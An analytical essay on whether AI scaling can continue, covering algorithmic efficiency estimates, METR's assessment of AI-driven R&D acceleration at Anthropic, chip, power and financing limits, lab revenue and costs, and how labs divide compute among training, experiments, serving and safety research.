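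Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a lab trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the lab reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To estimate the gain if compute stopped growing, the lab should instead train a model with 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If matching that model with 2025 methods takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5 times.

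The correction is small because the measurement covers only one year of growth in compute. By the next measurement, the method is part of the old scaling curve, so any further benefit from scale counts as progress from compute. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, which would make the overstatement even smaller.

This is a good answer to the worry that a decade of scaling has hugely inflated r, but even a small correction could matter if r is close to 1. In Davidson's example, the fall from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. If research inputs grow fivefold a year, r is about 0.7 when efficiency grows threefold and about 1.1 when it grows sixfold, so the central estimates from 2024 and 2025 fall on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. Reducing the higher value by a quarter would bring it down to about 0.8. Companies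 may measure gains in a way that needs a smaller correction, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle this.

His reply is also about how to measure a method after someone has found it. It doesn't answer XLab's point that finding the next method may take larger experiments.

### How far behind smaller models stay

If better methods spread quickly, a company that spends less might not stay far behind. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson of MIT predict in "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" that the gap will shrink because compute has diminishing returns.

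The refitted Chinchilla formula shows how this could happen. Suppose two companies both start at Chinchilla's level, where the reducible loss is 0.156. One increases its compute fivefold every year and the other doubles it. The gap in loss widens to 0.047 over about five years, then narrows, reaching 0.036 after ten years, because the leader has little reducible loss left to remove while the follower is still removing it. If both companies also adopt methods that triple efficiency every year, the gap starts to narrow after two and a half years.

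MIRI's estimate suggests that followers can match a particular ability even faster. If the compute needed for that ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, a company with a hundredth of the pioneer's compute could match it after roughly 14 to 20 months. By then the pioneer will have more capable models, and the follower may have used training data generated by the pioneer's model.

The MIT argument is weaker if customers care about more than the difference in loss. In the example, the follower has about five times as much reducible loss as the leader after ten years, and that ratio keeps growing. If errors on long tasks fall in proportion to reducible loss, the leader's model could manage tasks about five times as long. A small gap in average loss could then lead to a large gap in what the two companies can sell. Methods that work best at large scale would also help the leader more. So the argument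 is convincing for loss and simple tasks that both models can do well, but it doesn't establish that the most capable model will lose its commercial advantage.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Outsiders usually have to infer the effect of better methods from finished models. METR got a much closer look for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and records of spending on running AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted free tokens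 from Anthropic but no payment.

METR measured Anthropic's progress mainly by scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other evidence, METR says the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The acceleration in AI progress surprised METR's staff, who had thought that diminishing returns and the dependence on growing compute made it unlikely unless other inputs grew remarkably. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. They attribute most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they call this judgement substantially uncertain. They think other causes were important in late 2025.

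The 80% is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the additional 0.9, which is a little under 40% of current progress. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. In The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions keep the best evidence on what drives progress private.

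The published evidence is less decisive. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis make growth anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, and that including models from all developers makes it 1.4 times as fast. The result depends a lot on where the break in the trend is placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Mythos Preview, finds that growth is 1.86 times as fast with a break at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast with a break at the next model, Opus 4.6. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a sudden jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits METR's data quite well.

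Staff surveys add little evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

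The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance for the first speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So the second speed-up could be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

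That explanation is compatible with METR's finding on compute, since a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster. As a precedent, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the length of task AI systems could complete grew faster in 2024 and 2025, although compute costs did not rise any faster. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. People inside Anthropic also disagree about the explanation, and one researcher in the report favours a "non-AI factor" that the company blacked out.

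nostalgebraist worked from public scores, however, while METR saw the internal records and still judged that AI was the main cause by October. Zvi also points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, and that the newer internal models rule this out. It seems likely that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI deserves some of the credit. The 80% is an informed guess, and late gains from reinforcement learning could account for more of the speed-up than it allows.

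### What steady growth in compute still does

In its report, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Steady growth in compute can't explain why progress sped up, but it can still account for a large part of the progress, so the report doesn't show that compute no longer matters much.

In the estimate with the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's score rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 points a year after it. If growing compute supplied 9 points a year in both periods, better methods supplied 6.5 points a year before the break and 19.8 after it, about three times as much. Compute would then explain none of the acceleration but still account for nearly a third of the progress after the break.

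Compute also contributes to progress through research, because both AI assistants and the experiments Kaplan mentioned need it. If Anthropic doubled its pace by running far more agents, it used compute to develop better methods, and the gain would count as AI's contribution in an estimate like METR's.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise that each unit of progress takes more research than the one before. On this view, progress can stay steady while research productivity falls, because laboratories keep adding researchers, chips and now AI labour. The acceleration at Anthropic is compatible with this view. If AI multiplied the company's research effort by four and progress only doubled, each unit of progress would take twice as much effort as before. The fall in productivity would become visible once research effort stopped growing.

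METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute, including compute for experiments, over the next 12 months. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but METR isn't confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that research could continue at the same pace with a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's supply is still growing.

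*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts disagree widely on how much a huge supply of AI researchers would speed up progress, and argues that experiments are the best way to find out. A laboratory could give two similar research teams the same AI assistants but give one team ten times the compute for experiments, then test both teams' methods in a large training run. If the team with less compute did nearly as well, ideas would depend much less on compute than XLab's findings suggest.

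## How long money, chips and power can keep growing

METR found no serious shortage of compute at Anthropic, but it looked only 12 months ahead. For compute to keep growing after that, somebody has to pay for many more chips, factories have to make them, and power plants have to supply the electricity to run them. Even if the returns to scaling held up, training runs would have to grow more slowly once keeping up the earlier pace cost more than anyone could raise.

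### The cost of the largest run

Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, while a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. The cost of the largest run therefore grows about 3.6 times a year (5/1.4), or roughly 46 times in three years. Epoch AI estimates 3.5 times a year. Costs used to rise more slowly. In an older study, Epoch AI found that they had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

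The companies that own most of the data centres aren't raising their spending nearly as fast. According to the Financial Times, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers (capital expenditure) in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the 2026 plans at $720 billion to $740 billion after the companies' October results. Three more years of growth at that pace would multiply their spending by about 5.5. The cost of the largest training run, as a share of that spending, would rise about eightfold.

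Laboratories can cover that difference for a time, because a single training run uses only a small part of their chips. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that a system of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips costs nearly $5 billion. At the speed he assumes, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Spread over four years, the system's price comes to about $100 million a month, plus electricity. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than this. Yet Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Experiments and paying customers must have used most of it, so Anthropic could make its final training runs much larger by diverting chips from those uses.

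How long the largest training runs can keep growing at this pace depends on how fast a laboratory's fleet of chips grows. Suppose the largest run occupies a tenth of the fleet and grows fivefold a year. If the fleet's capacity grows fourfold a year, the run will occupy about 20% of it after three years. If capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, the run will occupy 80%, leaving little for customers. Epoch AI expects capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow roughly fourfold in 2026. But OpenAI was much closer to the limit in early 2025, when keeping to the trend would have tied up half its chips.

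Laboratories have also been training for longer. Since 2020 the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027. Beyond roughly that length, a laboratory does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, laboratories will have to increase the computing power behind each run fivefold a year, instead of about 3.6-fold, to keep total training compute on its current trend.

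### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow even if returns hold up, because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to multiply their spending a thousandfold in one step, since a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. They are more likely to raise it about tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each step takes longer than the one before because it depends on a slower part of the supply chain:

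| What the laboratory has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
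| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By this estimate, every tenfold increase adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. In mid-2025, OpenAI probably had a stock of compute worth over $15 billion, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

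Epoch AI gives several reasons why the delay could be shorter. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas one to two years is more typical. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and with better measures of a model's economic value, investors could see the likely returns before the model goes on sale.

The assumption that investors wait before funding the next step has so far been the weakest part of the argument. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of that capacity won't arrive until 2028 or later. Alphabet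 has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. These companies are paying for several steps at once, which saves time but makes a wrong forecast far more expensive. Dario Amodei said in early 2026 that if his estimate of Anthropic's growth were off by a year, "then you go bankrupt".

But construction takes time. In October Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity. Meta's Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

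### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov starts from the systems that laboratories train on. GPT-4's had about 24,000 chips in 2022. OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster ones in 2026, for about 160 times the computing power. That is growth of about 3.55 times a year. The cost of each system grows more slowly, at about 2.35 times a year, because chips improve:

| Year | Approximate cost of the largest training system |
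|---|---|
| 2024 | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | $770 billion |

In 2025, Nesov called the 2028 system "borderline plausible" and thought the 2030 one probably couldn't be built unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year. The computing power of training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years. Natural text would be running out at about the time this slowdown began.

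Readers of the essay questioned the 22-year estimate. One expected factories to keep increasing chip output by about 1.3 times a year and the chips themselves to improve by 1.2 times a year, for combined growth of 1.56 times. At that rate, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nvidia could also cut its prices if demand weakened, since its gross margin is about 75%. Nesov replied that removing chipmakers' avoidable margins would save less than three years, because it can happen only once.

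Another reader thought AI progress wouldn't visibly slow until 2031 or 2032, because labs need time to learn to use larger systems, and their methods would keep improving for a while on the chips they had.

Events since 2025 have made the 2028 system look much more affordable. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, SpaceX, which owns xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027 alone. The 2030 system, at $770 billion, is still hard to imagine. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably reach a combined trillion dollars in 2027, and that one system would take three-quarters of it. Nesov's slowdown may therefore come a year or two late, but two more years of growth at his rate would bring the price of one system to more than $4 trillion, and no plausible growth in revenue can support that pace for long.

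### Chips, memory and electricity

Chip production limits how much compute money can buy. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, Nvidia shipped about three times as much compute. That is slower than the fivefold growth in training runs, so each large run must take a growing share of the supply, even if chips are plentiful.

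Memory seems to be a particular worry. Nvidia had promised its suppliers $119 billion at the end of April and $390 billion by late October. It attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, which it would have less reason to sign if it expected memory to stay cheap and plentiful. The contracts should help Nvidia but may leave less memory for its competitors.

Chip factories are likely to become a tighter limit around 2028. In 2025, one of Nesov's critics estimated that AI chips used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. AI could therefore grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. Once that capacity is used up, growth will depend on new factories. These have lead times of four to five years, so any that open by 2030 must already be under way.

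Electricity limits how many chips can run. The largest AI data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, and Epoch AI thinks current trends can continue through 2030. OpenAI expects its total capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run used one gigawatt in 2026 and its power use grew at the same rate, it would need about six gigawatts in 2028 and nearly 40 in 2030. Oracle, one of the largest suppliers of data centres to AI companies, expects to have just over 10 gigawatts in total by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. A laboratory could spread a run across several sites, but it would still need the same total amount of electricity.

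The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that shortages of advanced chips and of power for data centres continued into late 2026. The shortages have raised costs and delayed projects, but capital spending still set records in the third quarter. Through at least 2027, money and construction schedules look more likely to slow growth than an absolute lack of chips or electricity.

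### Revenue against cost

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing gives the best recent figures for a frontier laboratory. The 2026 accounts are unaudited, and the first-quarter figures below are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | – | $1.7 billion loss |
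| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $1.0 billion profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $0.6 billion loss |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss is less alarming than it looks, partly because it includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It also used $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and high prices. The longer-term trend is favourable. Compute and infrastructure took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

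The slowdown in growth matters more. At 47% a quarter, revenue still grows about 4.7-fold a year, faster than the cost of the largest training run. If growth fell below about 38% a quarter, revenue would grow more slowly than that cost. Anthropic must also pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay this because it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion in November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). But it will need much higher revenue to pay the commitments due after that.

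OpenAI hasn't published its accounts, but the journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited figures for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, nearly four times its 2025 revenue, so the plan depended on rapid growth, outside money or both.

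Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but most no longer can. Over the 12 months to September, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital spending), down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, only Microsoft's was positive. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America estimates capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds much faster than a company can finish a data centre.

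Some investors already have doubts. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, wiping out $500 billion of market value, even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Three weeks later, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the range it had first proposed. They seem worried about how much the established companies are spending, but still willing to pay for AI.

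### The bubble argument

The main evidence against a bubble is that customers want more than the companies can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Anthropic rented $5 billion of overpriced compute because its earlier forecasts had left it short. The customers it had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much with it. A bubble should produce idle data centres, but there is little sign of them so far.

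However, scarcity in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in 2029, when much of the capacity now on order will be running. In a column in the Hindustan Times, Andy Kessler of the Wall Street Journal predicts that cheaper models will end the data-centre boom, though he doesn't say when. He reports that comparable Chinese open-weight models cost about 90% less than some American ones. If prices fall by 90%, customers have to use ten times as much to keep revenue level. He also expects small models on phones and personal computers to take over much of the work, and cites a Stanford finding that a small local model can correctly answer 88.7% of single-turn questions. As a warning, he cites Global Crossing, a heavily indebted telecoms company that failed because prices fell too fast, even though internet traffic was still growing.

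Price cuts haven't yet hurt Anthropic much. Lower prices and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Single-turn questions are also the easiest work to move to a small model, while companies that pay for an agent to finish a long programming job may get little from a cheap model that fails halfway through.

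A fall in the price of tokens may not reduce what a chip can earn. If better methods let the same chip produce ten times as many tokens, its owner can charge a tenth of the price and earn as much as before, provided customers buy the extra tokens. Cheap open models also need chips in data centres, unless they run on the customer's own device. So a price war could bankrupt a laboratory that had trained an expensive model while leaving the owners of data centres with plenty of business. The laboratory's losses matter more for the scaling strategy, because its profits are supposed to pay for the next training run.

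The companies' finances are also tied together in ways that could make a downturn worse. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and sell its models to their own customers. Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276 billion over the coming years whether or not it uses the capacity. Broadcom, which helps make chips for Anthropic, guarantees much of the debt that finances some of the chips Anthropic rents. Businesses outside this group buy Claude, so the revenue isn't just money passing between these companies. But if Anthropic's sales fell short of expectations, its investors and suppliers would lose money at the same time, and they are the companies most likely to finance the next expansion.

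Kessler is probably right that some of these investments will earn too little, because the commitments depend on several more years of very fast growth and laboratories can't all win the same customers. The current figures don't show that the whole build-out will fail. If new funding did stop, laboratories could keep enlarging their training runs for a while by giving them a bigger share of the existing chips. Computing power would then grow only slightly faster than chips improve. Nesov also expects this slowdown, but later.

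## How each view would have a lab spend its compute

A lab that gives its largest training run a bigger share of its chips has fewer left for reinforcement learning, experiments, serving customers and safety research, and fewer to rent to other companies. The final training run has been one of the smaller items in the budgets that outsiders can reconstruct, though it gets most of the attention in arguments about scaling.

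### What the known budgets look like

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 budget from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. The best figures for Anthropic come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which combines the filing's numbers with the outlet's own estimates.

| Use of compute | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
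|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion (26%) | $2.4 to $3.0 billion (27% to 34%) |
| All training and research | $5 billion (74%) | $5.9 to $6.6 billion (66% to 73%) |
| Final runs of released models (part of the row above) | about $0.5 billion (7%) | not disclosed |

Anthropic's ranges depend on how much the company spent on free access to Claude, and its training and research figure includes its staff's use of Claude. The two columns aren't fully comparable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing power when cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to its models, whereas OpenAI did not before 2026. OpenAI's models therefore took more compute to serve than its budget shows.

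OpenAI's split doesn't seem to have changed much since. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that the company expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, or about two-thirds, going to training.

Final training runs used an estimated 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, and models the companies never released. Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax's share fits that idea and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it.

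These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the money, because engineers keep the hardware busy during a final run, whereas experiments fail, wait for one another and leave chips idle.

Anthropic also evidently gave up a lot of revenue in the first half of 2026 to develop its next models. It earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it says that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could therefore have earned more that year by moving chips from research to serving, although the next customer might have paid less than the average one.

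### Why OpenAI made GPT-5 with a smaller run

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the decision with a rough example. If a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, a lab using the reasoning methods that appeared in late 2024 could match its performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

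Epoch AI also estimates that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In the example, tripling post-training compute costs another $4 million, while tripling pretraining compute costs another $400 million. A company that wanted the most improvement per dollar would choose post-training, even if it believed in the scaling laws for pretraining.

The advantage couldn't last once post-training began to require a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months.

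It is unclear why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which it had already paid for. A larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, so both the training and the experiments needed to get it right would have cost more. OpenAI also lacked enough good training tasks, and it was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding and many people had expected something called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks the cost of serving a larger model may have mattered too, but isn't sure, because OpenAI could have distilled the large model into a cheaper one.

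The decision is weak evidence that OpenAI had given up on compute. Its spending on research and training compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Transformer quotes Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, as saying that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is consistent with his view, though better methods could also explain it.

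### When serving costs more than training

The Chinchilla rule ignores the cost of serving a model after its release. Serving takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training. If T is the number of tokens served over the model's life, then

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

Serving a model takes more compute than training it once the number of tokens served, T, is more than three times the number of training tokens, D. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Serving 100 trillion tokens, about two years of output at OpenAI's reported rate in early 2024, takes another 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

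In 2023, Nikhil Sardana and colleagues showed that a company expecting this much use should train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla advises. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how far to go. Every model below has the same predicted loss and serves 100 trillion tokens, with compute in units of 10^26 FLOP:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training | Serving | Total |
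|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 600 billion | 40 trillion | 66 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 400 billion | 92 trillion | 230 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 300 billion | 230 trillion | 770 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

The model with 600 billion parameters is close to the best choice and saves about 18% of the total. A much smaller model wastes compute, and the smallest would need more than twice the estimated stock of good, distinct text. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, so serving may deserve even more weight. If each operation takes twice as much chip time in serving as in training, the best size falls to about 480 billion parameters and the saving rises to about 30%.

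A lab has to choose the model's size before it knows how popular the model will be, but the smaller model is a fairly safe choice. If nobody uses it, the lab has wasted 0.2 × 10^26 FLOP on extra training. If the lab builds the larger model and customers want 100 trillion tokens, it wastes almost 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The calculation assumes that two models with the same loss are equally useful. That may be wrong for reasoning models, since a larger model gained more from reinforcement learning in experiments by Khatri's team. A lab can avoid part of the problem by training a large model and distilling it into a smaller one, but this requires a second training run.

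Heavy use therefore brings in revenue for larger training runs but also gives the company a reason to keep its models small, so the training run that uses the most FLOP need not produce the model with the most parameters.

### The largest run, new methods, or half of each

Someone who accepts the case for scaling would give the largest run as many chips as the lab can spare and use most of the rest to make sure that run works. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said on a podcast that before a long run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". The small share of compute that OpenAI gives to final runs is therefore compatible with a strong belief in scaling. Labs can use experiments to prepare for the next big run or to look for something to replace it, and no published budget separates the two.

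Taken to an extreme, this approach would be a mistake even if the scaling laws hold perfectly. If OpenAI had put all $5 billion of its 2024 research compute into one final run, and this had made the run ten times larger, the reducible loss would have fallen by about a third on the refit. But fivefold annual growth in compute brings the same improvement in less than a year and a half, and OpenAI could move its research compute into a final run only once. If research triples efficiency every year, it matches the tenfold increase after about two years and keeps improving efficiency after that.

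If the belief in scale is wrong, the company loses the money it spent on the run and several months of chip time, and its rivals may have found better methods in the meantime. xAI's Grok 4 may be a mild case. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other labs had found through experiments. Andrew Lohn, who estimated the cost of matching a programming record through scale alone, said xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result".

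Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into innovation. Effort includes people as well as chips, but if a laboratory divided its compute the same way and halved its largest run, it would end up with about 13% more reducible loss. At fivefold annual growth in compute, that would put it about five months behind a rival that kept the run at full size. The delay doesn't grow as long as the share stays the same, and the research has to double efficiency only once to make up for it. This looks like good insurance for a company as rich as Google, but five months could be most of a smaller company's lead.

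The third approach is to spend almost everything on new methods, as Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, and LeCun's, Advanced Machine Intelligence, are trying to do. In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that his company's gap in research compute with large laboratories is smaller than it looks, because they spend so much on their products and on serving customers. His company had raised about $3 billion by then, less than the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024 alone on compute for research other than final training runs, so his argument was only partly right. It has become weaker since, because Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in six months of 2026.

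If scaling keeps working, companies like these could end up with no competitive model to sell. Their investors would lose a few billion dollars, far less than the cost of a failed data-centre programme. With few chips, they might also overlook a method that works well only at large scale. If they did find a better method, a richer rival could copy it and run it on far more chips. The approach makes more sense for the field than for any one investor, since everyone benefits if one of several such companies finds something better.

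### Keeping the option to stop

A company doesn't have to decide now whether scaling will keep working. Epoch AI expects investors to fund increases of about tenfold and to reconsider after each one. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a company that spends $1 billion on compute is considering a thousandfold increase. It can spend $1,000 billion immediately, or it can go in steps, spending $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1,000 billion. If there is a 70% chance after each of the first two steps that the results justify going on, the company has a 49% chance of reaching the last step. Its expected spending is then $10 billion + 0.7 × $100 billion + 0.49 × $1,000 billion, or $570 billion.

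This comparison assumes that only a full-size system in a world where scaling works earns anything. A company that builds the full-size system right away needs a payoff of more than $2,040 billion to break even on average, while one that scales up in steps needs about $1,160 billion. If everything succeeds, the step-by-step company spends an extra $110 billion on the intermediate steps, but it loses only $10 billion if the first step fails. The intermediate steps also show whether a training method still works at a larger size, which is hard to learn any other way.

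Investors seem to share this view. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

Using the option takes time, and a bolder rival may get there first. It is also useful only if the result of each step helps predict the result of the next. On Altman's value curve, a company that stopped at the first loss would miss the payoff. The company should therefore decide before each step what result would make it stop. Otherwise it can explain away any disappointing result as the dip before the payoff.

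Contracts signed years ahead also weaken the option. Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google and Amazon, but it can leave its deal with SpaceX on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. It can also stop a training run without wasting the hardware, because it moves the same chips between training, research and serving customers.

A lab can also recover some of the money by renting out chips. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes renting part of its Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month while training Grok 5 at one of them. This works well for a company whose own models are behind, but it would work badly if scaling disappointed everyone, because all the labs would then have chips to rent out at the same time.

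### Compute for safety research

A lab that ranks projects by what they add to revenue or benchmark scores will tend to put safety research last, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. One solution is to set aside a share of compute for it in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

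The promise was vaguer than it sounded. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI delivered 5% of that amount each year while its total compute grew 2.2-fold a year, the team's share of the total would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.5% in the fourth.

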